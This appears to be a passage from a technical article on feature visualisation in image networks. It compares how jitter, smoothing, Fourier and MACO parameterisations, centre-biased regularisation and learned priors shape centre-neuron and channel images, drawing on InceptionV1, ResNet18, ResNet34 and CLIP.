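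After ReLU, the score of the alternating image with black at both ends, which was the best before, falls from 16/7 (about 2.29) to 40/21 (about 1.90). Its negative, with white at both ends, now scores 2 and is the best. The bars are still packed as tightly as possible, and only their alignment has changed, as it did when we padded the layer with zeros. In an image 224 pixels wide, shifts of up to 24 pixels leave the weights unchanged across the middle 176 pixels. The weights fall off in the outer 24 pixels on each side, which may make a channel image fainter at its edges.

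That calculation assumes a stride of one. With a stride of two, the earlier alternating image scored a perfect 4 at one alignment and 0 after a one-pixel shift. Jitter that uses both alignments equally reduces its average to 2. The channel objective therefore loses activation, but only the part that depended on the image's position on the grid. Real networks contain many strided layers, and Zhang, in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, says they cause the same sensitivity to small shifts that Azulay and Weiss measured.

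Lucid's tutorial gives an example of how much transformations lower the objective. It maximises channel 476 of InceptionV1's mixed4a layer for 512 steps under different transformations and prints the final objective. The value is 2,420 with no transformations and 1,853 with jitter of 2 pixels, a drop of 23%. Padding, two rounds of jitter (8 and then 2 pixels), scaling and rotation together lower it to 1,196, about half the value without transformations.

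These are single runs, and Lucid computes each value on the transformed image, so the values might differ less if they were computed on the finished pictures without the transformations. A two-pixel shift is much smaller than the 16 pixels between neighbouring neurons in mixed4a, so it probably removed fine detail tied to the grids of the first few layers, which jitter is meant to suppress.

### Longon's settings for ResNet18

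The problem with the centre neuron came up in practice in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024), which used Lucent to make centre-neuron images for seven of the network's eight blocks. Each block adds the output of its convolutions to its input, and Longon needed images for the input, the convolution output and their sum. Longon then compared how strongly these images excited particular neurons, so an image that failed to excite its own target would have spoiled the measurement.

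Longon found that high jitter did not reliably produce a high activation on the centre neuron once optimisation had finished. Longon therefore kept the transformations of *Feature Visualization* but varied the jitter with depth, always setting the second shift to half the first. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) repeats both the finding and the settings.

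The jitter values in the table below come from Longon. The spacing and receptive field follow from the network's strides and filter widths, by the formula given earlier. The fourth column shows how many neurons the picture would move under the standard recipe's maximum shift of 24 pixels.

| Block | Pixels between neighbouring neurons | Receptive field, pixels | Standard shift, in neurons | First jitter chosen, pixels |
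|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 | 43 | 6 | none |
| 2.0 | 8 | 67 | 3 | none |
| 2.1 | 8 | 99 | 3 | 4 (pre-sum layer) |
| 3.0 | 16 | 147 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3.1 | 16 | 211 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 4.0 | 32 | 307 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 4.1 | 32 | 435 | 0.75 | 16 |

Longon doesn't explain why the settings vary as they do, but the reason may be that the same shift spans more neurons in early blocks than in late ones. In block 1.1, the standard shifts would move the image by up to six neurons in every direction. Ascent would then raise the average activation over a 13-by-13 window of 169 neurons, but the result would be presented as one neuron's. In the last two blocks, the same shifts are too small to reach the next neuron.

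This is an inference, and stride alone doesn't fully explain the settings. Blocks 3.0 and 3.1 have the same spacing, yet Longon used 4 pixels in one and 16 in the other. Receptive field size fits better, since it grows from block to block and the chosen jitter never falls. A shift of 24 pixels is more than half the width of the receptive field in block 1.1 and about a ninth of it in block 3.1. Longon may also have tried several values and kept those that worked. Neither paper reports how much high jitter reduced activation, so we can't tell whether, in a typical failure, the centre neuron was slightly less active or not active at all.

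### Activation against legibility

Longon accepted images that were harder to interpret in exchange for stronger activations. The benefit of jitter is easy to see in Mahendran and Vedaldi's visualisations of AlexNet's "tree frog" output, where the image made with jitter has larger and crisper structures than the one made without it.

Jitter helped less in other comparisons. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* optimised random windows of 227 × 227 pixels on a canvas of 272 × 272, which amounts to jitter over a range of 45 pixels. The images were often crisp, but their colours remained unnatural and they still contained repeated fragments that didn't form a sensible whole. Adding jitter brought no visible improvement when the researchers already penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

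The nine-pixel example suggests why jitter doesn't prevent repetition. A class output is a single unit, so optimising with jitter raises its average over many windows, as it does for a centre neuron. One way to get a high output in every window is to scatter pieces of the object across the canvas so that each window contains some. Jitter may even encourage repetition in such cases, though the study didn't test this. The study's remedy included keeping the windows near the centre of the canvas.

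More jitter doesn't always make a picture more legible. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) tried four strengths of transformation on features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. The mildest setting above zero, with jitter of 1 pixel, rotation of 5 degrees and scaling of 1.1, was best in most comparisons on the model's own channels. But the strongest, with 16 pixels, 45 degrees and 1.8, changed the picture of one sparse-autoencoder feature from a muddy crowd into a clear cable-like structure that matched the feature's dataset examples. The paper increased all three transformations together, so its results can't separate the effect of jitter from that of rotation or scaling.

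Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that running the optimisation several times and keeping the image with the highest activation doesn't always give the most legible image. The TRIBE v2 model predicts human brain activity from the features of a video network. They optimised images to raise its predicted activity in seven brain regions, with five random restarts for each. For the region associated with faces, the restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing images by inspection.

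The evidence for this is thin. The clearest face in the published grid replaced the original result in that cell because it was the best face the method had ever produced, so the five faces are not a fair sample of restarts. A second comparison in the same study supports the point better. A colour image with high-frequency texture over the face reached a predicted activation of 0.343, almost the same as the 0.339 reached by a clean greyscale image. A photograph of a real face reached 0.080.

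Choosing an image by inspection is also risky, because a researcher who expects a face will tend to pick the image that looks most like one. Publishing all the restarts with their activations is safer, because readers can then compare the chosen image's activation with the others.

That number should be measured on the finished image with every transformation switched off. The value printed during optimisation is for one random shift, rotation and scale, so it can be high even when the centred image scores low. Values from runs with different transformations are also not comparable. A single pass of the untransformed image through the network gives the centre neuron's true activation and the rest of the channel's map. In the nine-pixel example, the map would reveal the two-copy image by showing 4 on either side of the centre and −4 in the middle. Such an image still shows what the filter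 detects, but it is the wrong stimulus for an experiment on the centre neuron.

Finishing with some steps without jitter doesn't always fix the problem. When the objective is the activation before ReLU, plain ascent from the jittered image turns pixels 4 and 6 black and pixel 5 white. This restores the activation to 4, but it redraws the part of the image that jitter had shaped. When the objective is the activation after ReLU, the centre neuron has no gradient at the two-copy image, so the extra steps change nothing and the run has to start again with less jitter.

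## Smoothing, frequency limits, centring and learned priors

According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size doesn't prevent the high-frequency patterns that unregularised ascent produces. Longer runs bring out some of what the unit detects, but these patterns still dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce fewer such patterns, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

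Noise can strongly activate a unit because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear unit has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by about 15, and a person would hardly notice the change. A neuron with weights of the same size that sees only an 11 × 11 patch (363 values) would gain less than 0.04. Noise should therefore be a bigger problem for units with large receptive fields.

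The remedies differ in how much they assume about natural images. Stronger assumptions give more realistic pictures, but also make the pictures more likely to contain things the unit doesn't respond to.

### Blur and total variation

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a greyscale image I it is

TV(I) = Σ_(i,j) √[(I_(i+1,j) − I_(i,j))² + (I_(i,j+1) − I_(i,j))²],

and the objective becomes J − λ · TV(I), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single row of pixels, TV is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The table applies it to the nine-pixel image and the filter (−1, 2, −1).

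| Image | Centre neuron before ReLU | Sum over the channel after ReLU | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 − + − 0 0 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| − − − − + − − − − | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| − + − + − + − + − | −4 | 16 | 16 |

The first two images excite the centre neuron equally, but the second has less variation because its dark surround continues to the border. For any λ between 0 and 1, the second image is the best one for the centre neuron. The penalty therefore changes six pixels outside the neuron's receptive field.

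For the channel mean, each copy of the feature adds 4/7 to the objective and 4 to the total variation. The best image has four copies at full contrast if λ is below 1/7 and is blank if λ is above 1/7, so total variation doesn't favour one copy over four in this example. A λ of 0.5 preserves the centre-neuron image but makes the channel image blank. Summing over the channel instead of averaging would raise the limit from 1/7 to 1.

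Blurring the image at every step removes closely packed fine features faster than isolated ones, though it weakens both. Consider a mild blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using the weights (1, 2, 1)/4. One such blur turns every pixel of the alternating image grey, except perhaps at the border, while the activation of the single centred copy falls from 4 to 0.5. Blur acts as a penalty that grows with frequency, so it also suppresses real edges.

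Total variation softens edges less, because it penalises a change from black to white along a row equally whether the change is abrupt or gradual. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found that a small blur alone left images too soft, while total variation alone gave fairly good ones. Blur did just as well when the researchers combined it with jitter and reduced its radius during the run. The wide blur at the start helped establish the overall structure, and the narrower blur later let the details sharpen.

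### Changing waves instead of pixels

Another approach blurs the gradient instead of the image. This slows the growth of high frequencies but still lets them form if the gradient keeps pushing for them. *Feature Visualization* does this by describing the image as a sum of waves, its Fourier representation, and optimising the strength and position of each wave. As Fel and colleagues write it, the image is

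x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds the coefficients that the optimiser changes, w boosts the low frequencies, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and F⁻¹ converts the waves back into pixels.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so an optimiser working on pixels directly would have to adjust them together. Wave coefficients are much less correlated, and w scales them so that every frequency has about the same energy. *Feature Visualization* also removes the correlation between colours, which it measured on the training set. This is preconditioning, which changes the direction and speed of the ascent. It doesn't move the peaks, but the ascent can end at a different one. Preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

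For a centre neuron, the change of coordinates can make ascent alter pixels that the neuron takes no input from. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, one step of plain ascent on z changes the image by an amount proportional to F⁻¹(w² ⊙ F(g)), which is a blurred copy of g. In the nine-pixel example, g is −1, 2, −1 on pixels 4 to 6 and zero elsewhere. Blurring it with (1, 2, 1)/4 gives −1/4, 0, 1/2, 0, −1/4 on pixels 3 to 7, so the step darkens pixels 3 and 7, which are outside the neuron's input.

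Real Fourier waves span the whole image, so structure can appear far outside the centre neuron's receptive field. This is an inference from the algebra, not a reported measurement. An easy test is to replace everything outside the receptive field with grey. This cannot change the neuron's activation, so any structure it removes was a by-product of the method.

A channel objective already has a gradient across the whole image, so the spreading matters less. Boosting low frequencies probably makes broad structure appear first, which would affect the size and spacing of the copies. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* combine this method with the channel objective, so we can learn little from them about its effect on a centre neuron.

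### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Boosting low frequencies works poorly in some newer networks. Fel and colleagues optimised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters over it. These images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. The researchers did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

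Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude r (how strong it is) from its phase φ (where its peaks fall). It sets every magnitude to the average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)).

MACO optimises an image's phase and keeps its magnitude fixed, because in experiments people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. VGG16 identified 90% of the images MACO made for a ResNet's classes, compared with 20% of those made with the Fourier method.

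MACO fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes at the average for natural images, which limits both centre-neuron and whole-channel pictures. A pattern that repeats exactly contains only waves that fit a whole number of times into its period. The natural averages are not zero for other waves, so MACO rules out exact tiling, though it still allows many slightly different copies. The fixed magnitudes also set the sum of the squared pixel values, so the image must have a certain amount of contrast somewhere. A centre neuron in an early layer takes input from only a small patch, so most of this contrast will probably end up outside the patch, as texture that the neuron does not detect.

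At each step, MACO also adds random noise and enlarges a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. For a single neuron, such a crop moves the picture even more than jitter does, so the result should resemble a channel image. For a class output, every crop has to excite the class, which may lead the optimiser to scatter parts of the object across the image. In tests on another vision transformer, removing the crop raised the class score from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. Both changes made the images less like photographs.

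Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found highly repetitive patterns in MACO's class images for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Fel and colleagues deal with repeated or unimportant parts by making pixels transparent where the gradient was weak during optimisation. This hides parts of the finished image but doesn't change what the optimiser produces.

MACO's benchmark scores all come from class outputs, and its pictures of internal units come from maximising whole channels. Neither set of experiments tests the centre neuron.

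### Centre-biased regularisation

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* tried to prevent repeated objects by controlling where in the image the optimiser draws. In its examples, which were class outputs of CaffeNet, earlier methods had produced several ostrich heads without bodies for "ostrich", and many lighthouses or pieces of them for "beacon", although a typical training photograph of a beacon shows one lighthouse. The researchers noticed that very strong smoothing tended to leave a single blurry object in the middle, so they aimed to produce that object first and then sharpen it without letting new fragments form.

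Each iteration has two steps. The first changes the image to raise the class score, and the second replaces it with a nearby image that has low total variation. A closeness weight controls how near the replacement must stay, so a small weight gives strong smoothing. The first three phases run for 150 iterations each:

| Phase | Canvas width, pixels | Learning rate | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
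| 1 | 227 | 11 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 272 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 327 | 1 | 2 |

At the start of the second and third phases, the algorithm enlarges the canvas by 20% and scales the existing picture to fit. The network still takes an input 227 pixels wide, so each iteration optimises one patch of the larger canvas. The patch's centre must lie within a small square in the middle of the canvas, whereas ordinary jitter would choose the patch from anywhere. Central pixels therefore receive more updates than those near the edge. The lower learning rate and weaker smoothing preserve the object from the first phase and let its details develop.

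The last two phases sharpen the picture. The algorithm keeps only the central 127 × 127 pixels of the 227 × 227 gradient, about 31% of its area. Phase 4 does this for 30 iterations in the middle of the canvas. Phase 5 runs for 10 more iterations and takes patches from anywhere on the canvas, to even out the sharpness between the middle and the edges.

The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments. For "milk can", the method produced one can in the middle, whereas the earlier procedure had produced several. The researchers judged this by eye and warn that the method does not guarantee a single object.

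These repeated fragments appeared even though every image maximised a single unit, as in the bell pepper example. The same study's images of hidden units suggest that this happens because a class output takes input from the whole image. Units in convolutional layers often showed one centred object, while units in fully connected layers, which take input from every position in the layer below, were more likely to show several. Maximising a single neuron, even a centre neuron, therefore doesn't guarantee one object if the neuron's receptive field covers the image.

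Centring would do little for a neuron in an early layer, because its gradient already fits inside the 127-pixel crop. At the seventh convolution of ResNet34, for example, the gradient is only 59 pixels wide. For a channel, the crop would limit the tiled area but not prevent tiling, since a 127-pixel square has room for 11 × 11 separate copies of an 11-pixel feature.

### Priors learned from photographs

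A learned prior replaces these simple rules with a model of what images look like. One version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so it searches only among pictures the generator can make. *Feature Visualization* says learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the prior and which from the network under study.

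VITAL uses real images as references instead of using a generator. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches that excite the unit most. VITAL then optimises an image so that the activations in each channel of the network under study have the same distribution as those of the references, rather than maximising the target's activation directly.

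To compare two feature maps, VITAL sorts the activations in each and takes the mean squared difference between the sorted lists. If the reference is the nine-pixel image with one centred copy, its sorted activations after ReLU are 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The alternating image gives 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, so its loss is 34/7, or about 4.9. An image with one copy shifted a pixel to the left has the same sorted list as the reference, so its loss is zero. The method therefore controls how often a feature appears but not where, and it will still produce repetition if the reference photographs contain it.

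For inner units, VITAL ranks the patches by the channel's average activation over all positions, so its target is the whole channel, not the centre neuron. It also weights activations by relevance, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the target. For example, many bird photographs contain grass, and this weighting should keep the grass out of the visualisation of a beak detector.

CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, identified the class of 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL has part of this advantage because it copies the statistics of photographs from the correct class.

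For 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's images activated the units slightly more than the photographs did on average, while images from MACO and the Fourier method activated them less. The lower activation is surprising because both of those methods try to maximise it. They may have succeeded on the enlarged crops used during optimisation but not on the finished pictures.

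Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model as the prior. Their goal is a distribution of pictures instead of a single best picture. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

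q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of picture x under the prior, s(x) is the activation score and β sets how much the score counts. To sample from q approximately, the method runs the diffusion model as usual. At each stage it takes the model's current estimate of the finished picture, measures s on it, and nudges the process in the direction that raises s.

The score combines two ways of summarising a feature map:

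s = 0.3 · (maximum over positions) + 0.7 · (mean over positions after ReLU).

Zhou and colleagues report that this mixture is more stable than the maximum alone and helps suppress repetitive texture. In the nine-pixel example, the single centred copy scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the alternating image scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. The mixture therefore still favours tiling, but by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.7 for the mean alone. If the pictures show one object, the prior must be part of the reason.

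They tested the method on sparse features from DINOv3, an image network, and for comparison had MACO maximise the same score. The MACO images are therefore neither centre-neuron nor ordinary channel images.

### Objects and settings that come from the prior

A prior can add a coherent scene even without a generator. Centre-biased regularisation produced a single milk can with no setting. When the researchers started from an average of 15 training photographs, and that average contained a blurry brown surface, the result was a milk can on a table. Photographs of milk cans often include such surfaces, so the table may help to excite the output. We can't tell from the image alone, because the starting picture already contained a rough version of the table.

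Similarly, VITAL's pictures of "agaric", a type of mushroom, show the whole mushroom without relevance weighting but mainly the cap with it. This suggests that the output depends little on the stem. The pictures of the whole mushroom are easier to recognise but less faithful to what the network uses.

Görgün and colleagues also added photographs from other classes to the references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. The references changed the pictures considerably while ResNet50's classifications stayed the same, so a correct classification doesn't show that everything in the picture affects the network's output.

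Zhou and colleagues found the same with a diffusion prior. They also guided the pictures towards a text description of a great white shark, while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The content of the pictures changed markedly as their match with the text rose from 4 to 41. Many different pictures can therefore excite a feature about equally, and the prior or any extra guidance determines which one appears.

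The prior's training images also matter. Replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces lowered one automatic measure of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48 but barely changed another. The researchers also warn that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

Raising the guidance strength weakens the prior's influence. For one feature, raising the average activation from 6.2 to 16.2 roughly doubled the distance between the guided pictures and the diffusion model's ordinary output. Comparing pictures at several strengths can therefore help separate the feature from its setting. For another feature, weakly activating pictures showed green surfaces with court markings, while strongly activating ones consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. The court may still activate the feature, but the ball matters more at high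 activation.

A centre neuron can influence only the pixels inside its receptive field. At the seventh convolution of ResNet34, that field covers about 7% of a 224×224-pixel image. If a diffusion prior completed a photograph around that patch, the other 93% would come from the prior, however well it fitted the patch.

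## Side-by-side pictures from InceptionV1, ResNet34 and CLIP

Few researchers have published centre-neuron and channel images together, and those who have mostly judged them by eye. The broadest set of observations is in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which displays every channel in nine layers of InceptionV1, from 3a to 5b, with a comment on each layer. (Lucid calls these layers mixed3a to mixed5b.)

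### InceptionV1, layer by layer

Each of these layers applies filters one, three and five positions wide in parallel, so channels in the same layer can have receptive fields of different sizes. The table lists the narrowest and widest receptive fields in each layer, calculated from the network's filter widths and strides, alongside the appendix's observations. The input image is 224 pixels wide.

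| Layer | Receptive field, pixels | What the appendix reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | 27–59 | Textures, tiled across the frame |
| 3b | 59–91 | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 107–171 | Complex patterns and some parts of objects, such as dog eyes |
| 4b | 171–235 | Clearer parts of objects, with more context |
| 4c | 235–299 | Wheels, houses, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 299–363 | Particular kinds of animal snout, and some unrelated mixtures |
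| 4e | 363–427 | Particular animal species, complex textures, mixtures of similar-looking things |
| 5a | 459–587 | Specific subjects that are harder to make out |
| 5b | 587–715 | Mostly collages |

The pattern tiles in 3a because the receptive fields are small, and a centre-neuron image would also show how far the pattern extends. When copies join end to end, a short bar can look like a long stripe, and only an isolated copy shows where one neuron's input stops. The channel image is better for judging texture. Its copies differ slightly, so a detail that recurs in most of them probably helps activate the filter, while one that appears only once may come from the starting noise.

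Context starts to matter by layer 4b, where one channel responds to trees in front of sky and ground. Its channel image has to activate neurons at many heights in the frame, so it may contain several bands of sky and ground. A centre-neuron image needs only one of each, so it would show more clearly whether the sky belongs above the trees.

At 4c, according to the appendix, looking at the neuron objective instead "can often help" because the features have become complex. This is also the first layer in which every channel's receptive field is wider than the image, so the neuron objective no longer confines the picture to a patch. The neuron objective probably helps because of two effects described earlier: large copies of a feature interfere with one another in a channel image, and the centre neuron depends most on pixels near the middle. The appendix contains no measurements that would test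 this explanation.

For a channel that responds to dogs on leashes, the centre-neuron image could show whether the leash has to be attached to the dog, while a channel image might scatter fur and straps over the frame. Neither image can establish the appendix's stronger claim that some units respond only to dogs on leashes, because testing that requires photographs of dogs without leashes. For a wheel detector, the centre-neuron image helps show how many wheels belong to the feature. A channel image may contain many wheels only because of the averaging, but if two wheels also appear in the centre-neuron image, the pair may be part of the feature.

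The second picture probably adds less in 5b. That layer's map has only 7 × 7 positions, and the centre neuron can take input from the whole image, so both objectives can produce a jumble of parts. The appendix recommends photographs and several deliberately varied images for this layer.

The appendix lists only a few examples from each layer and has no count of how often the neuron objective helped. Readers can choose their own examples in Youngjin Shin's interactive reproduction of *Feature Visualization*, which covers more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units and offers both objectives.

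### Reading one channel from two pictures

Channel 447 of layer 4c is a good test of interpretation because researchers have also examined its weights. OpenAI used it as an example when introducing Microscope, a public catalogue of unit visualisations made with Lucid, and described it as a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in 4c that responds to wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top.

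A channel image might show wheels and panes of glass scattered throughout, while the centre-neuron image shows panes above a single wheel. A reader who saw only the channel image would probably infer that the channel detects vehicle parts in any arrangement. With only the centre-neuron image, the reader would infer that it detects the side of a car, but might also take the colour of the bodywork to be part of the feature when it arose by chance in one run.

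Averaging before ReLU hides such an arrangement, as it did for the eye and the nose, but a threshold can reveal it. In a column of nine positions, for example, the neuron at each position adds the window activation one place above it to the wheel activation one place below it. In the last column of the table, each neuron also subtracts 1 from this sum and applies ReLU.

| Picture | Centre neuron before ReLU | Sum over the column before ReLU | Sum after subtracting 1 and applying ReLU |
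|---|---|---|---|
| Window at position 4, wheel at 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wheel at position 4, window at 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The threshold requires both parts to be present together, so even the channel total then distinguishes a car from one with its parts swapped.

A side view of a car with its upper and lower halves swapped, each half still upright, would decide between the two readings. The channel's highest activation should barely change if it detects parts in any arrangement, but fall sharply if it detects the layout. Turning the whole photograph upside down would be a weaker test, because the window detector might fail on inverted windows. The unswapped photograph used for comparison needs a visible seam in the same place, in case the seam itself lowers the activation.

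In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah considers a similar choice between explanations for channel 409 of layer 4b. The photographs that excite it show dog heads, but a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of fur that grows only on heads, could select the same photographs. The optimised image combined snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, so Olah concluded that the channel detects something more like a whole head. This argument is stronger if the image came from a single neuron, because a channel image can bring a snout and eyes together just by packing copies closely. Olah doesn't specify in the slides which objective was used. A photograph of a dog's head cut up and rearranged would test the conclusion, since detectors of snouts or fur should still respond to it.

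Inspecting an image can also suggest too narrow a reading. The main article of *Feature Visualization* describes an image for channel 143 of layer 4a with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggest the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together with a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so fur texture became the better reading. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

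That diversity term compares how strongly pairs of channels are active together, summed over all positions:

G_ij = Σ_x Σ_y a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j].

Shuffling the positions leaves every G_ij unchanged, so the term can separate fur from eyes but doesn't directly reward different arrangements of the same parts. Varied images therefore can't replace a centre-neuron image for questions about layout.

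The layout in a centre-neuron image can also mislead. *Zoom In* describes a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way. Left-facing and right-facing detectors excite it from different sides, positioned so that the snouts can meet at one point. Two heads can therefore raise a single neuron's activation at once. Olah and colleagues found the geometry in this unit's visualisation impossible but still informative, and photographs supported their interpretation.

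### Channel 18 of ResNet34

Kobayashi and Shouno made both kinds of image with the same settings. They trained ResNet34 on ImageNet and visualised channel 18 in the first max-pooling layer and in the third and seventh convolutions. Each run started from an image of zeros and took 31 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1.

They compared the results with averages of real image patches. For each neuron, they took every validation photograph that gave it a positive activation, cut out the neuron's receptive field and averaged the patches. The centre-neuron images resembled these averages. In higher layers, the averages showed only simple trends, while the optimised images showed more detail.

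One would expect this resemblance from a nearly linear neuron. If the neuron computes w · x, and the pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C, the average of the patches that excite it is proportional to C · w, which is the filter blurred by the correlations between neighbouring pixels. For example, if the filter is (−1, 2, −1) and pixels are correlated only between neighbours, at 0.5, the average patch is proportional to (0, 1, 0). It loses the filter's dark sides, which the centre-neuron image, (−1, 1, −1), keeps. In deeper layers, a neuron may respond to quite different patches, and averaging them loses still more.

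So the agreement with real patches is good evidence that the centre-neuron images from early layers show something the network uses. It is weaker evidence for deeper layers, where the average is too vague to confirm the extra detail.

Kobayashi and Shouno called the channel images "good-looking" but found that they varied with the experimental conditions. They don't say which conditions mattered or show the variation. The blank starting image may have contributed to it. Away from the borders, every neuron in the channel receives the same input at first. Neighbouring neurons in these layers are 4 pixels apart, so the channel gradient in the interior can only produce a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. Apart from rounding errors, any larger structure has to spread inward from the borders, where padding makes the neurons differ. At the seventh convolution, this influence can reach the middle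 of the image in two steps.

The centre-neuron objective doesn't have this problem, because choosing one neuron already breaks the symmetry. Random starting noise would break it for the channel too. *Feature Visualization* used more than 80 times as many steps, so some of the variation in the channel images may also come from stopping this short run while the copies were still forming.

This comparison covers only one channel number in one network, and its three depths aren't independent examples. Kobayashi and Shouno found that a channel keeps similar characteristics from layer to layer because ResNet's skip connections carry it forward. They also judged the resemblance by eye. A simple addition would be to run each finished image through the network and record both the centre activation and the channel mean. That would show how much lower each kind of image scores on the measure it wasn't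 optimised for.

### Curve detectors

*Zoom In* describes a family of units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit responding most strongly to a different orientation. Optimising an image for one of these units reliably produces curves. Olah and colleagues treat this as evidence that curves cause the unit to fire, since everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more.

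That is slightly too strong for regularised images, because jitter and Fourier optimisation can add structure that isn't needed to activate the unit, but the central point holds. The optimised image for one of these units, 3b:379, has a curve and no clock, although many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks and might suggest a clock detector.

The pictures also show small lines at right angles to the curve and different colours on its two sides. Olah and colleagues list both as secondary preferences of the units, so these fine details are not just noise.

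*Zoom In* doesn't state which objective produced its curve images, but the sizes of the curve and the receptive field suggest how centre-neuron and channel images should differ. A circle with a radius of 60 pixels is 120 pixels across, while a neuron in 3b takes input from a region at most 91 pixels across, so it can cover little more than a quarter of the circle. The centre-neuron image should therefore contain one arc, and the channel image many arcs with the same orientation. Even if neighbouring arcs joined into a longer line, no single neuron would respond to all of it.

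The case for curve detection doesn't depend on which objective was used, because visualisation is only one of seven arguments. The others are:

- photographs that excite the units
- synthetic curves
- rotated photographs, which excite one unit less and the next unit more as they turn
- the weights that build the detectors
- the later units that use them
- a reimplementation with weights set by hand

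This is much stronger support than most published visualisations have. In slides from 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. Examples chosen from those units will make inspection look more reliable than it is for the rest.

Looking at channels one at a time can also miss features spread over several channels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on these early layers to recover curve detectors missing from the original family.

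### Which objective did the CLIP pictures use?

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies the image side of CLIP. Its best-known example is a neuron that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes the evidence for this neuron as visualisations of the whole channel and of one position, together with photographs that activate it.

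The original article gives no basis for using its figures as such a comparison. Its overview shows one optimised picture per unit, chosen from "regular or faceted feature visualization" to illustrate the unit best. Its figure of emotion units uses faceted images, and its comparison of the Spider-Man unit with a human brain cell uses images that the unit responds to. The article doesn't say whether the optimised pictures came from the channel mean or from one position. We can't tell from the word "neuron", because the article uses it for whole channels, and a researcher can visualise a channel through its centre neuron.

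Faceted visualisation steers the image towards a theme such as faces or text. The researchers first train a simple classifier, with weights w, to recognise the theme from the activations g(x) of a lower layer. They then maximise

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where f turns those activations into the original objective and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose f is linear and gives three lower-level features the weights (2, 2, 0), while the theme classifier gives them (1, −1, 3). The formula then rewards the features with weights (4, 0, 0). It doubles the part of the unit's input that fits the theme and ignores the third feature, which the unit doesn't use. Simply adding the classifier's score would give (3, 1, 3), and the picture would fill up with a feature that is irrelevant to the unit.

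Because f can be a single activation or a channel mean, faceting is independent of the choice between neuron and channel. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, labels its images by theme: "any", "text", "face", "logo", "architecture", "indoor" and "nature". Two pictures of one CLIP unit may therefore differ because their themes differ, even if both use the same objective.

The researchers also chose the labels by hand, after looking at hundreds of stimuli for each unit. In a sample of 50 units from the final convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and another 18% to be mixtures with interpretable facets. They based these judgements on all the evidence together. Nobody measured how well a reader could interpret a unit from one picture, or whether a channel image would help more than a centre-neuron image.

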